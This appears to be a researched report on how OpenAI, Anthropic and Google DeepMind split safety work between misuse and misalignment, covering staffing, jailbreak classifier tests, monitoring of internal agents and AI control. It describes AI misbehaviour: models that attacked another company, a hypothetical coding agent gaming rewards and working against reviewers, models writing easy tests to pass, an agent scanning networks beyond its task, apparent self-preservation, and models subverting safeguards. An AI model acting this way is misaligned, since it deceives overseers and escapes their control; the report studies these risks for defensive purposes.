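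The delays were expensive, so these measures are better evidence of priorities than a new job title. But in 2026 OpenAI did not say how many people moved, for how long, or how much computing power the monitoring takes, so outsiders cannot check the size of the effort. In 2023 the company did give a number, and then fell far short of it.

### Two readings of the record

Critics say OpenAI has spent these years getting rid of anyone who could say no. famesystems counts Preparedness as the third specialised safety team the company has dissolved, though it would be the fourth if both AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment were included. Constantin thinks the most important change in July was that no single team could see all the catastrophic risks together any longer. Stan notes that the July merger was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research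 lead. Critics of these arrangements worry that a research chief has a strong incentive to finish the next model, and so may not be the best person to supervise those who might delay it.

OpenAI says safety is now part of how it builds models. In a statement to Wired, Chen said that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. A researcher who is involved during training can change how the model is trained. If a separate team first sees the model when it is nearly finished, it can still object, but by then a fix may be slow and expensive.

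There is some evidence for the company's view. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work on one task for a long time. While a limited number of employees were using it, the model failed in new ways that the company's existing tests had not caught. OpenAI stopped access, built new tests from the failures, improved the model's alignment and added monitoring that follows a whole task instead of single steps. Then it restored limited access. A team working only on theories about superintelligence might well have missed these problems. But this is the company's own account of its success, and OpenAI noticed the problems only after its existing tests had missed them.

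The break-in is evidence that OpenAI's old structure worked badly, but it too leaves open whether the new one works better. OpenAI admits that early warnings in May did not reach the leaders who needed them. This happened before the merger and the change to Preparedness.

The critics have much the better case for 2024, at least on misalignment. OpenAI turned down requests for chips from the team it had set up for the problem, closed that team, and lost about half of its AGI safety staff if Kokotajlo was right. The record for 2026 is more mixed. OpenAI may have around 200 safety staff, if the estimate reported by Mentat is roughly correct, so the end of a seven-member team affects only a small part of the total. After July the company also held back its largest training run for the sake of alignment and security, which suggests it still cared about both. But it did so only after its models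 had attacked another company, and a safety organisation should ideally act before that happens.

Neither reading is much help in judging how OpenAI divides its effort between misuse and misalignment. Superalignment worked only on misalignment, so its closure was a clear loss for that work. Since then OpenAI has mostly rearranged groups that work on both risks, and outsiders can no longer estimate the split even roughly from the groups' names.

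### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. The newspaper later named them as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It did not say what the information was or who received it.

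The three gave their side in a public letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Korbak linked the dismissal to his communication with METR, the nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the break-in. He was told that the problem was how he had communicated, and he answered that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes that OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests.

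OpenAI replied on 9 October that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust.

Both accounts could be partly true. Korbak's job could have been to talk to METR, and he could still have told METR something that company rules did not allow. OpenAI may also have enforced a vague rule more strictly because the subject was embarrassing. Outsiders can't tell which account is closer to the truth without knowing what the researchers shared, and only OpenAI can release the findings of its investigation.

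At least two of the three worked on misalignment, so the immediate loss was to that work, but three people are a small part of OpenAI's safety staff. The larger concern in the letter was that the way OpenAI talked about the dismissals had made employees afraid to disagree openly about safety. The letter also urged the company to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors in.

If employees become more cautious, it will also be harder to find out how OpenAI divides its safety effort. Most of what outsiders know about the 20% pledge comes from people who talked to a reporter anonymously, some because they feared for their jobs.

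## Anthropic's safeguards and alignment teams

Anthropic separates work on misuse from work on misalignment more than OpenAI does. Its Safeguards organisation deals mainly with how people use Claude, while separate research teams study the models themselves. The separation is incomplete, however, and the people who test for dangerous capabilities belong to neither group.

### Who does what

Policy staff in Safeguards write the rules on what users may do with Claude, and enforcement analysts apply them. According to one Anthropic job posting, *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Integrity & Authenticity* (2026), the analyst in this role designs automatic enforcement and review procedures, reads content that the detection systems have flagged, and tells the policy staff when a rule works badly in real cases.

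Engineers build the detection systems. They train classifiers on synthetic (machine-written) data, according to Anthropic's *ML/Research Engineer, Safeguards* (2025). They also look for harm spread over several exchanges, such as a coordinated cyberattack in which each request may look harmless.

The Threat Intelligence team investigates the serious cases. Its leads come from detection tools, enforcement staff, outside partners and public sources, according to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*. Investigators work out what the user was doing and, where the evidence allows, who it was. They ban the accounts and share their findings with the people who maintain the classifiers and rules, and sometimes with governments. The team also looks for new ways to get past Anthropic's safeguards, according to *Jacob Klein*, RSA Conference's profile of the team's head.

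On the research side, Anthropic's Alignment team is responsible for understanding the risks of AI models and keeping future ones "helpful, honest, and harmless". Jan Leike, who came from OpenAI's Superalignment team, co-leads this work, according to a profile by MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. A separate team works on interpretability.

The two sides also focus on risks from different periods. Safeguards concentrates on "present day and near future harms", according to *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*, a recruiting post debated in 2025. Its staff work with outside experts to test how Claude handles subjects covered by the usage rules. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* describes research teams working on risks that may arrive later, such as AI systems doing AI research without supervision.

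### The Frontier Red Team

A red team plays the attacker to find weaknesses. Most red teams do this to protect their own organisation, but Anthropic's Frontier Red Team tries to protect everyone else from the company's models. It measures what Claude could do in cybersecurity and biology, and what it could do when acting on its own.

The Frontier Red Team's results help determine which protections a model needs. *Inside the Anthropic 'Red Team' tasked with breaking its AI models* (Goldman, 2025) reports that these results led Anthropic to release Claude Opus 4 under "AI Safety Level 3" in 2025. This level requires tighter security against theft of the model and safeguards against questions whose answers could help someone build a chemical or nuclear weapon. A finding by the team can therefore create a lot of work for Safeguards, which has to build and maintain the protections.

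In September 2025 the red team was part of the policy division, under co-founder Jack Clark, while Safeguards was under the technical leadership. Clark told Goldman that this was deliberate, because the team's evidence is meant to inform public debate as well as company decisions. Jen Weedon, who studies red teaming at Columbia University, pointed out that a red team's place in a company shapes the team's incentives. She thought this arrangement probably gave Anthropic leverage in Washington.

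Weedon's point has some bearing on the split between misuse and misalignment. Anthropic introduces the team's blog as research on what AI models mean for national security. National security officials already worry about weapons and cyberattacks, so a team that writes for them has a reason to lean towards misuse. The team also studies autonomy, which is more relevant to loss of control.

The team's work may also not all be safety work. In a résumé for a congressional hearing, its head, Logan Graham (2025), describes his job as "evaluating and enhancing advanced capabilities of AI models". Such enhancement may be a normal part of evaluation, since testers often have to improve a model's performance to learn what it can do at its best. But methods that improve a model's performance can also be commercially useful.

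### Where the two sides overlap

Work on misuse and misalignment overlapped most clearly in the Safeguards Research Team, set up in 2025. Anthropic announced the team on its alignment researchers' blog, right after releasing a new kind of jailbreak classifier. The team planned to work closely with the rest of Safeguards and test its methods on the live product. One expected benefit was a chance to spot early signs of misalignment, which a team that only ran experiments might see much later.

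Engineering jobs can also combine work on misuse and misalignment. Anthropic's job posting *Software Engineer, Safeguards* includes building systems to detect "unwanted model behaviors" alongside preventing misuse. Safeguards also uses probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its text, and the posting for machine learning engineers lists interpretability experience as an advantage. Interpretability researchers may therefore have helped prevent misuse without changing teams.

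Safeguards Labs, a newer group, focuses more clearly on misuse. It tests ideas on stored usage data, then on a small part of live traffic, and hands the good ones to the teams that run the product. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Safeguards Labs* lists among the group's work finding malicious accounts, detecting abuse and training Claude to refuse dangerous requests reliably without refusing too many harmless ones. The group is meant to have about three researchers for each software engineer, which makes it a research team within a mostly operational organisation.

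### The few published team sizes

Anthropic gave the Future of Life Institute no staff numbers, and the public figures cover two fairly small groups. The Frontier Red Team had 11 people in December 2024, according to a Wall Street Journal story by Sam Schechner, and about 15 in September 2025, according to Goldman. The Safeguards Research Team began with ten named members, including its leader, Mrinank Sharma.

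That total of about 25 people excludes Alignment Science, Interpretability and the rest of Safeguards. The figures are also more than a year old, so they can't be used to calculate a ratio for 2026.

Anthropic's publications are a poor guide to how many of its staff work on misuse. Its research site credits the Alignment team with 51 posts, the Frontier Red Team with 38 and Interpretability with 35. The Frontier Red Team is explicitly tasked with publicising its findings, which probably explains much of its total. The site's descriptions of its research teams mention Safeguards only as a partner of Societal Impacts, which studies how people use AI. A reader relying on the site could easily conclude that hardly anyone at Anthropic works on misuse.

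### From trust and safety to Safeguards

Safeguards teams grew out of departments, usually called trust and safety, that social networks, marketplaces and payment companies created to deal with people who used their products to harm others. Policy staff wrote rules on what users could post, sell or pay for. Moderators applied the rules to material that users had reported or software had flagged, and considered appeals. Investigators pursued organised abuse, such as fraud rings or networks of fake accounts spreading propaganda. There was too much material for people to read, so engineers built software to find the worst of it.

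Anthropic recruited leaders from this field. Vinay Rao became its head of trust and safety in September 2023, according to The Org's *Vinay Rao*. He had fought fraud at Google, led risk work at the payments company Stripe and run trust and safety at Airbnb. At YouTube he oversaw analytics, detection and reports to regulators, according to Tech Policy Press' *Vinay Rao*.

Klein, who leads Threat Intelligence, worked on threat intelligence at Google and then built the trust-and-safety organisation at Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange. His teams there covered investigations, data science, operations and product policy, which is close to what Safeguards does now.

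Anthropic renamed its Trust & Safety team Safeguards between 2023 and 2025. *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI*, which Anthropic published some time after July 2023, mentions a Trust & Safety team alongside Alignment, Interpretability and three others. By 2025 Rao's title was head of Safeguards. He has since left for ROOST, which builds open-source tools for safety teams. In August 2026 Anthropic still listed enforcement jobs under "Safeguards (Trust & Safety)".

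Anthropic listed the machine learning engineers who build misuse classifiers separately, under "AI Research & Engineering." Safeguards seems to have become a trust-and-safety department with a machine learning group attached, and the two groups have different training and probably different ideas of what the job is.

OpenAI started with a similar structure but was splitting up its trust and safety division within months of Rao's arrival at Anthropic. Anthropic's choice makes its trust-and-safety staff easier for outsiders to identify, although they can't tell from it how many there are.

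### What the new teams inherited

Trust-and-safety methods work best on abuse that happens often. If a marketplace blocks 99% of fraudulent listings, some buyers lose money, but the company can refund them, study the listings it missed and adjust its filter the next day. The methods are much weaker against something that has never happened and could kill a very large number of people. Nobody can train a classifier on past attacks with AI-designed pathogens, and a 1% failure rate might be unacceptable. This is one reason Safeguards needs synthetic data and people who attack its defences on purpose.

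Experience investigating abuse on social networks carries over better. Following a state-backed hacking group across many accounts is similar work whether the group uses a social network or Claude. Experience with opponents who change their methods every few weeks is also useful, and many academic researchers don't have it. This experience is little help against a misaligned model, though, because there is no user to ban.

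The safeguards team also inherited a broad set of duties. The integrity analyst in the job posting works on election manipulation, fake online personas, stalking and surveillance, and may have to respond to urgent cases on weekends around major elections. Six of Anthropic's other analyst postings in 2026 were titled *Cyber Harm*, *Child Safety*, *Access Controls & Identity*, *Violence and Extremism*, *Human Exploitation & Abuse* and *Safety Evaluations*.

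Only the cyber job is plainly about catastrophic misuse as most safety researchers use the term. The jobs on access, extremism and evaluations could be partly about it. Counting each of those three as half gives a total of 2.5 of the seven roles, or a little over a third. This estimate is very rough, partly because Anthropic may have filled its jobs on biological weapons earlier. Still, it suggests that counting all enforcement staff as working on catastrophic misuse could overstate the number by a factor of two or three.

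The error is smaller when measured by payroll than by headcount, because enforcement staff are paid less and so make up a smaller share of payroll. Anthropic offered the integrity analyst $285,000 to $330,000 a year, the machine learning engineers $350,000 to $500,000, and the research engineers in Safeguards Labs up to $850,000.

Some of the other analysts could arguably be counted too. An analyst who has spent years finding networks of fake accounts could help trace a hacking group in an emergency, and all the analysts use much the same software. Child protection and work against trafficking are worth doing, but they are weak evidence of how seriously a company takes the risk of a biological attack.

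### What the classifiers cost

The cost of classifiers is the best public evidence of what Anthropic spends on preventing catastrophic misuse. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that the classifiers that block help with biological weapons account for "close to 5% of total inference costs" in some models. Inference is the running of a trained model to answer users, so the figure leaves out training and salaries.

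A newer system adds only about 1%, according to company figures repeated by the blogger eido-askayo (2026) in *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift*. Amodei's 5% may include more than one classifier, so better engineering may not explain the whole gap.

Either percentage could be a lot of money. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, with an adjusted operating margin of 11%, which implies costs of about $15 billion. If a third of this went on running models (an invented share), classifiers would cost $250 million a quarter at 5% of that amount, or $50 million at 1%. The lower figure is $200 million a year, enough to pay about 600 enforcement analysts at the top of the advertised salary range. On these assumptions, Anthropic might well spend more on computing power for misuse classifiers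 than on the people who work against misuse.

Amodei writes that the classifiers cut into Anthropic's profit margins, and he worries that competitors will drop theirs to save money. He compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, where each company gains by dropping its classifiers but all of them would be better off if everyone kept them. When he wrote, nothing required companies to keep their classifiers, so he wants industry standards, outside checks and perhaps legislation. Falling costs would help too, because a company that saves 1% by removing its classifiers has much less reason to do it than one that saves 5%.

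Anthropic's August 2026 account of its alignment and security work includes no matching figure for alignment, and one would be hard to produce. Running a classifier adds to the cost of every conversation, while an alignment experiment uses computing power once. Much of the training that makes Claude behave as intended also makes it a better product, so an accountant could reasonably count it as spending on either alignment or product development. A large bill for classifiers could therefore accompany either a large or a small budget for alignment research.

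A lack of cash is unlikely to hold alignment research back. Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it when it filed its prospectus in October 2026, according to Mowshowitz. It has committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power, and he expects it to need more. Alignment researchers are more likely to be short of chips, which they have to share with the teams that train and run the models, as the Superalignment team did at OpenAI.

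Mowshowitz also thinks the prospectus plays down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety and treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. That is a little worrying, but companies write prospectuses to attract investors, who may not want to hear about research that delays products. Anthropic's actual spending could be quite different from what the prospectus suggests.

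### Moves between teams and companies

Anthropic moved researchers from model training to safeguards and security in spring 2026, but at least one prominent hire that year went to alignment. Andrea Vallone had built OpenAI's "model policy" research team and led its work on how a chatbot should respond to users who show signs of mental distress or rely on it too heavily. She joined Anthropic in January 2026 to work on alignment (Field, 2026, *An OpenAI safety research lead departed for Anthropic*).

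Vallone's subject would be familiar to a trust-and-safety department, and Anthropic's Safeguards engineers also build systems to protect users' wellbeing. Whether such work counts as safeguards or alignment seems to depend on the method. A filter that detects harmful conversations belongs to Safeguards, while training the model to respond well is closer to alignment.

The best-known departure was that of Sharma, who resigned as head of the Safeguards Research Team on 9 February 2026 and published his letter to colleagues on X. He wanted work that better fitted his values, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Safeguards Lead Sharma Steps Down Over Values and Risk*. In the letter, he described a world in danger from many connected crises, of which AI was only one, according to Northeast Herald's *'World in peril'* (2026). He also wrote that humanity was nearing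 a threshold where its wisdom had to grow as fast as its power to affect the world.

NDTV reported that some commentators concluded Anthropic had compromised on safety. The timing encouraged this view, since the company had just released Claude Opus 4.6. The letter gives it a little support, because Sharma wrote that organisations find it hard to let their values govern what they do and described pressure to set aside what matters most, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic Safeguards Lead Resigns, Warning ‘The World Is in Peril’*.

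But that is not a claim that Anthropic weakened a particular safeguard. *A coincidence that felt consequential* (2026), an opinion piece in South First, reads the letter as a lament rather than an accusation, which seems right. When Leike left OpenAI, he made a far more specific complaint, that his team had struggled to get computing power.

Some headlines also inflated Sharma's position. Business Today's *Anthropic's head of AI safety Mrinank Sharma resigns* (2026) gives him a title that would cover Safeguards, Alignment and much else, but he led a research team that had started with ten people. He had worked on both misuse and misalignment, including defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism, which is misuse, and the tendency of chatbots to flatter users, which is a mild form of misalignment. He planned to study poetry, write and move back to the UK, which would take him out of safety research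 at least for a time.

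## Google DeepMind's joint plan and the techniques that serve both aims

Google DeepMind covers misuse and misalignment in a single plan, the April 2025 paper by Shah and colleagues that defines the two risks by who has bad intent. The plan deals only with incidents severe enough to significantly harm humanity. With most new technology, a company can release a product in stages and fix problems as they appear, but Shah and colleagues think harm this severe calls for defences that are ready before anyone has seen the danger, even though some may prove unnecessary.

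Google DeepMind's researchers find it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030, so they favour methods that a company could add to today's training at short notice. They also assume that abilities grow fairly smoothly as developers add computing power and research effort. If so, the company can test its defences on each model before a much more dangerous one exists. A sudden jump in ability would undermine the plan for both misuse and misalignment.

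### Blocking access to dangerous abilities

The plan against misuse begins with evaluations of dangerous capabilities. Protections are expensive and can get in the way of useful work, so Google DeepMind adds the strictest ones only when a model is close to being able to give real help with severe harm. The company then adds refusal training, monitoring and user vetting, and guards the model's weights (its trained parameters) against theft.

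Testers then attack these defences. Their results go into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The company can argue that a weak model can't do the harm, but for a strong one it has to argue from how much difficulty its testers had in getting dangerous help. Shah and colleagues say that turning this difficulty into an estimate of overall risk needs more research.

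The plan has several layers because no single layer is reliable. Refusal training has a fairly shallow effect, and a little extra training can undo it. Shah and colleagues also doubt that training alone can make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. They point to image recognition, where a similar problem remains largely unsolved after a decade and more than 9,000 papers.

Even good layers of safeguards have limited value if only one company has them, because a criminal can switch to another developer's less secure model.

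### Training the model and limiting the damage

The company first tries to prevent misalignment by training a model to pursue the intended goals. It also uses AI control to limit the damage if that training fails. Interpretability research could support both efforts.

Training can go wrong even when the rewards seem sensible, because different goals might earn the same rewards. Shah and colleagues imagine a system that writes code and earns a reward whenever its changes go into use. It learns to get changes accepted, which for a while looks the same as learning to write good code. Once the developers give it more permissions and check it less, the system ends up working against the people who would reject its changes.

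Shah and colleagues worry most about a powerful system like this, which knows its long-term goal is unwanted and deliberately takes power from people to achieve it. They are unsure how likely it is. In April 2025 they thought flawed rewards were very common and expected models to become good at planning. But they had not yet seen a model pick up an unwanted long-term goal in this way, and they rated that step anywhere from very unlikely to plausible.

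### The size of the safety team

Google DeepMind reorganised its safety work in 2024, setting up an AI Safety and Alignment organisation under Anca Dragan, who also leads an AI safety lab at UC Berkeley. Sumability's *DeepMind Forms New AI Safety Group to Address Harms Like Bias*, a brief online summary, lists harmful medical advice and biased answers among the organisation's concerns. Only part of its work therefore deals with catastrophic risk.

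That part is the AGI Safety and Alignment Team. According to *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, the team's August 2024 summary of its work, it grew by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in the first part of 2024, so it nearly doubled in about 20 months. Asked by a reader how big the team was, a member replied that any number between 30 and 50 was defensible, depending on who was counted. This implies 16 to 26 people at the start of 2023.

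These numbers exclude colleagues who worked on the safety of current products or on resistance to attacks, so they miss much of the company's misuse work. Within the team, some people worked on alignment and others on Frontier Safety, which covers the company's frontier safety framework and dangerous capability evaluations. Frontier Safety had until then focused mainly on misuse. The team did not say how many people it had, so readers can't calculate the ratio of misuse to alignment staff, even from this unusually open answer.

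In February 2025, Rohin Shah, the plan's lead author, wrote in *AGI Safety and Alignment Google DeepMind is hiring* that Anthropic's safety team was probably much larger than Google DeepMind's, and that OpenAI's had probably been about the same size before people started to leave. Shah also wrote that a lack of computing power wasn't holding up any of the Google DeepMind team's projects, and expected a small percentage increase in staff to achieve about ten times as much as the same percentage increase in computing power. OpenAI's Superalignment team, by contrast, was short of computing power. Shah was recruiting, though, and had a reason to reassure applicants about computing power.

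No newer headcount is public, but Farquhar and Shah (2026) say in *We're hiring! (July 2026)* that the 2025 plan has changed little in outline and that more of the team's effort will go into putting research into practice. Shah and Farquhar (2026) report in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that Frontier Safety has spread across a huge number of teams at Google. Many people on those teams probably have other duties, which would make it even harder to count the staff who work on misuse.

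Dragan now co-leads post-training (the later stage of training, which shapes how a model behaves) for Gemini, Google's main AI model. In a June 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, Shah said the safety team's role is advisory. Shah can take an objection to Dragan, who can recommend against a launch, and Google's chief executive can overrule them both. The safety team answers to someone who also helps produce the next model, as OpenAI's has since its July 2026 merger.

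### Which techniques help against which risk

The table classifies nine common techniques by how much they help against each risk. Some of the entries are matters of judgement.

| Technique | Misuse | Misalignment | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Yes | A little | It teaches a model to turn down harmful requests, but a misaligned model can do harm that nobody requested. |
| Classifiers | Yes | A little | They can block dangerous content whatever the cause, but their main purpose is to stop people from getting it. |
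| User vetting | Yes | No | It keeps dangerous people away from the model but does nothing about the model's own behaviour. |
| Security of model weights | Yes | Yes | It makes it harder for thieves to take the model and for the model to copy itself elsewhere. |
| Removal of dangerous knowledge | Yes | Partly | A model can't use knowledge it lacks, but it keeps general abilities such as planning and coding. |
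| Interpretability | Yes | Yes, in principle | It can reveal dangerous requests, and perhaps one day hidden aims. |
| Monitoring of agents | Partly | Yes | It can catch harmful actions, including some that a criminal ordered. |
| Better human oversight | A little | Yes | It helps people reward the right behaviour in training. |
| Capability evaluations | Yes | Mainly at low scores | A model that can't do something dangerous can't do it for anyone, but a high score says little about its aims. |

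Interpretability is usually regarded as alignment research, but Google DeepMind has already put it to practical use against misuse. Its interpretability team had put much of its effort into sparse autoencoders, a method for splitting a model's internal activity into separate ideas. The results on practical tasks were mostly negative, according to Shah and Farquhar, and the team moved on to other methods, including probes. It helped build probes into Gemini's defences against misuse. Anthropic's Safeguards staff also use probes.

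Developers can remove dangerous knowledge by filtering it out of the training data or by altering the model after training. Filtering means sorting all the data into harmful and harmless, which is expensive and somewhat inaccurate. Researchers dispute whether current methods of altering the model truly remove the knowledge.

Filtering can also help with misalignment. A few years ago, some researchers wanted to train models on more writing about AI alignment so that the models could help with the research. Shah told 80,000 Hours that opinion has since reversed, because a model might learn from such writing to act like a malicious AI, and because a misaligned model would benefit from knowing its developer's safety measures in detail. A company could use much the same filtering software for both risks, but it would have to decide separately what to remove for each.

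Better human oversight is much more specific to misalignment. In one Google DeepMind study, people checked facts in AI answers with help from another AI. Seeing the evidence the assisting AI had found helped them a lot. But when they also saw its reasoning and how confident it was, they could trust it too much and become less accurate overall. This finding is useful for training a model on human judgements, but it would do little to stop a criminal from misusing the model.

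Another example is a training method that 80,000 Hours discussed with Shah. A model that writes both a program and the tests for it can cheat by writing easy tests first and a bad program later. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for passing the tests also encourages the model to write easy ones. The new method rewards each step only for how good it looks to an overseer at the time, so writing easy tests brings no extra reward later. This removes the incentive to cheat even if the overseer would never have noticed the cheating. It may also prevent the model from finding brilliant solutions that the overseer doesn't understand.

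In 2024 a member of the team wrote, in the discussion of *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, that most of the work needed to make current products safe has little relevance to misalignment. The team member thought research might slow down about tenfold if the team did only this work, but saw some benefit in it because practical work reveals problems that researchers would not have thought of.

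By July 2026 the team had become more optimistic about practical work on aligning current models. Shah and Farquhar think that progress there has a good chance of carrying over to future models that could greatly speed up AI research. But in their hiring post from the same month, they expect that much of the work on current systems will not carry over to the ones that pose significant risks. These views are compatible if the team picks its projects carefully, but together they suggest that even alignment work on current models may not transfer to later ones.

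### The same monitor for users and agents

Suppose a company has a monitor that reads text and estimates how likely it is to be part of a cyberattack. (The numbers here are invented.) The company first uses it on customers' requests. Of a million conversations a day, 50 are real attempts at an attack. The monitor flags 45 of those, along with about 1,000 harmless conversations, or 0.1% of them. A slower model that costs more to run rereads everything flagged and clears 90% of the false alarms, which leaves about 145 cases a day for human reviewers. Shah and colleagues recommend this kind of arrangement, where a cheaper monitor passes suspicious cases to a better one.

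In one of the 145 cases, a customer wants to scan a hospital's network for weaknesses. Scanning is a normal part of security work, so the reviewer has to find out who the customer is and whether the hospital agreed. If the hospital did not agree, the company bans the account.

The company then uses the same monitor on its own AI agents, which carry out 10,000 tasks a day for its engineers. One agent, assigned to update a piece of software, starts scanning other machines on the company's network. The monitor detects the scanning, as it did in the customer's request. This time the reviewer doesn't need to investigate anyone's identity, because the agent's instructions are on file and don't include scanning. The company stops the agent and looks for the cause. It may also have to change how it trains the model, since other copies could do the same.

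The monitor can also be much more sensitive when it watches agents. At the old setting, it would raise only about ten false alarms a day. If it flagged 20 times as many harmless tasks, the company would still have about 200 to reread, far fewer than the 1,000 from customers.

The company can therefore reuse the monitor's ability to recognise an attack and the system for passing cases on, but it can't simply reuse the definition of harm. An agent that deletes the wrong files does damage that looks nothing like a cyberattack, so the company would need new examples to train the monitor on and people who know what each agent is supposed to do.

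Monitoring a company's own agents is especially important for guarding against misalignment. Shah told 80,000 Hours that a misaligned model can probably cause trouble more easily inside the company, where it has many permissions, than outside, where it has no access to its own weights. Google DeepMind has connected monitors to the agents it uses internally, and Shah and Farquhar say the team is still improving the monitors' performance and coverage.

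### Safeguards against a model that resists them

The agent in the example made no attempt to avoid the monitor, whereas AISI's warning about misuse safeguards concerns a misaligned model that deliberately works against them. Most of these safeguards protect a model from outsiders and assume the model itself isn't an opponent, so they offer little protection if it is. Refusal training, for example, relies on the model to refuse.

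AISI therefore studies separate measures, called control protocols, that are meant to work even if the model tries to subvert them. They range from ordinary computer security to AI monitors and human audits. The methods for testing them come partly from misuse work, where testers play a malicious customer. In a control test, they instead instruct or train the model itself to attempt a safe imitation of real harm, and see how far it gets. People who are good at testing misuse safeguards may thus be useful in control research, even if the safeguards they test aren't useful there.

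AISI's warning is about what the safeguards are designed to do, and does not measure how badly they would perform. They may still help against some of today's misaligned behaviour. Shah told 80,000 Hours that most reported examples of scheming do not look much like a competent AI with ambitious aims of its own. In one case that Shah and Farquhar describe, a model seemed to be trying to preserve itself, but researchers found that ambiguous instructions explained its behaviour. A filter for cyberattacks could well stop a model that attacks a network through confusion or carelessness. The filter is much weaker evidence of safety for a capable model that misbehaves on purpose, which is the main concern in loss of control.

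Control also has limits. AISI believes it becomes unreliable once models are too capable for human auditors to keep up. Farquhar and Shah expect safety to depend on control measures in the near future, but alignment is the only approach they know of that might keep working as models improve. A company that neglected alignment because its safeguards and control worked well would be badly prepared when control stopped being reliable.

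### When alignment makes misuse easier

Work on one risk can also make the other worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment methods probably increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. They consider a future AI that is better than people at virtually all intellectual work. Such an AI might take power from humanity if it is misaligned, but if it reliably does what its operators want, they could use it to take power themselves.

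They reason that an unreliable AI makes a poor weapon, because someone carrying out a long and complicated plan needs a system that follows instructions at every step. Human feedback makes models more helpful and predictable, which is useful to honest and dishonest people alike. Corrigibility, a common goal in alignment research, means that people can correct a system after building it, so whoever gains control of the system can also redirect it to harmful ends.

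Partial success could be especially bad, because a method might make a model obedient enough for a criminal to use without making it much less likely to act against humanity.

Human feedback also teaches models to refuse harmful requests. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer this objection by arguing that people regularly get past these refusals, and that a model with no training in helpfulness or honesty would be much less dangerous. Their answer seems right, but it is a weak argument for doing less alignment research. Companies have strong commercial reasons to make their models helpful anyway, so the research may add only a little to the risk of misuse.

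The argument is most convincing when applied to people who control how a model is trained. Developers can use alignment methods to give a model whatever goals they like, and so can a government that coerces them or a thief who steals the weights. The argument is less convincing when applied to ordinary customers, who usually can't retrain the model freely and who face monitoring and vetting as well as refusals.

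The risk of misuse also depends on whose goals the system serves. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reject the claim that alignment makes misuse more likely by definition, because an AI aligned with the interests of everyone it affects would not help one group dominate the rest. But they doubt that such alignment is enough protection in practice, because people could later use the same alignment methods to change the system's goals. They acknowledge that their conclusion is speculative and that they examined only a few methods.

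If they are right, a company that makes its models more obedient also needs to be more careful about who can give them orders. Security for model weights becomes more important as alignment improves, so some spending to prevent misuse is part of the cost of doing alignment well.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that several approaches largely avoid the trade-off. One is robustness research, which tries to keep a model's behaviour stable on unfamiliar or hostile inputs without giving it new goals, although a very robust model that starts out with bad goals may be harder to correct. They also favour AI control, which can limit the damage a model does without making it more obedient. They emphasise governance most, such as slowing the race between developers, requiring outside risk assessments before release and making companies liable for harm. These measures could reduce either risk without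 increasing the other.

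## Anthropic's jailbreak classifiers and the case for misuse work

Anthropic has published detailed tests of its Constitutional Classifiers, filters meant to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. These tests are some of the best evidence for devoting a large share of safety effort to preventing misuse, since little alignment research produces such concrete numbers.

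### From written rules to a filter

The developers begin with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what the model may and may not help with. For example, the model may explain high-school chemistry but not how to purify restricted chemicals. Listing permitted subjects is essential because it keeps the classifier from blocking too many harmless questions.

The next step is to turn the rules into training examples. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) generated questions covering each rule, with harmful and harmless answers, using a language model that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests. They then had models translate and reword these examples, put them in the style of known jailbreaks, and invent new attacks. They also added ordinary harmless questions from contractors so that the classifier would learn what normal use looks like.

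Finally, the developers train two classifiers on these examples. One reads the user's request. The other reads the answer as the main model writes it and, after each word or part of a word, estimates how likely the whole answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system cuts the answer off. A lower threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more harmless answers.

When a new danger appears, the developers can rewrite the rules and generate new examples instead of collecting them by hand. Sharma and colleagues suggest the same method could cover threats from misaligned models, but they tested it only against people looking for weapons information.

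### The first tests

The January 2025 paper covers two versions of the system, and it is easy to mix up their results.

Anthropic tested the first version, a prototype, by offering up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten forbidden questions. It recruited participants through HackerOne, a company that runs reward programmes for finding security flaws. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying. None of their 113 reports got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so Anthropic could not have sold it.

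The second version was much more practical. In an automated test with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts, 86% succeeded against Claude alone and 4.4% against Claude with the classifiers. Running the classifiers added 23.7% to computing costs. Refusals of ordinary requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, which is too few to rule out chance.

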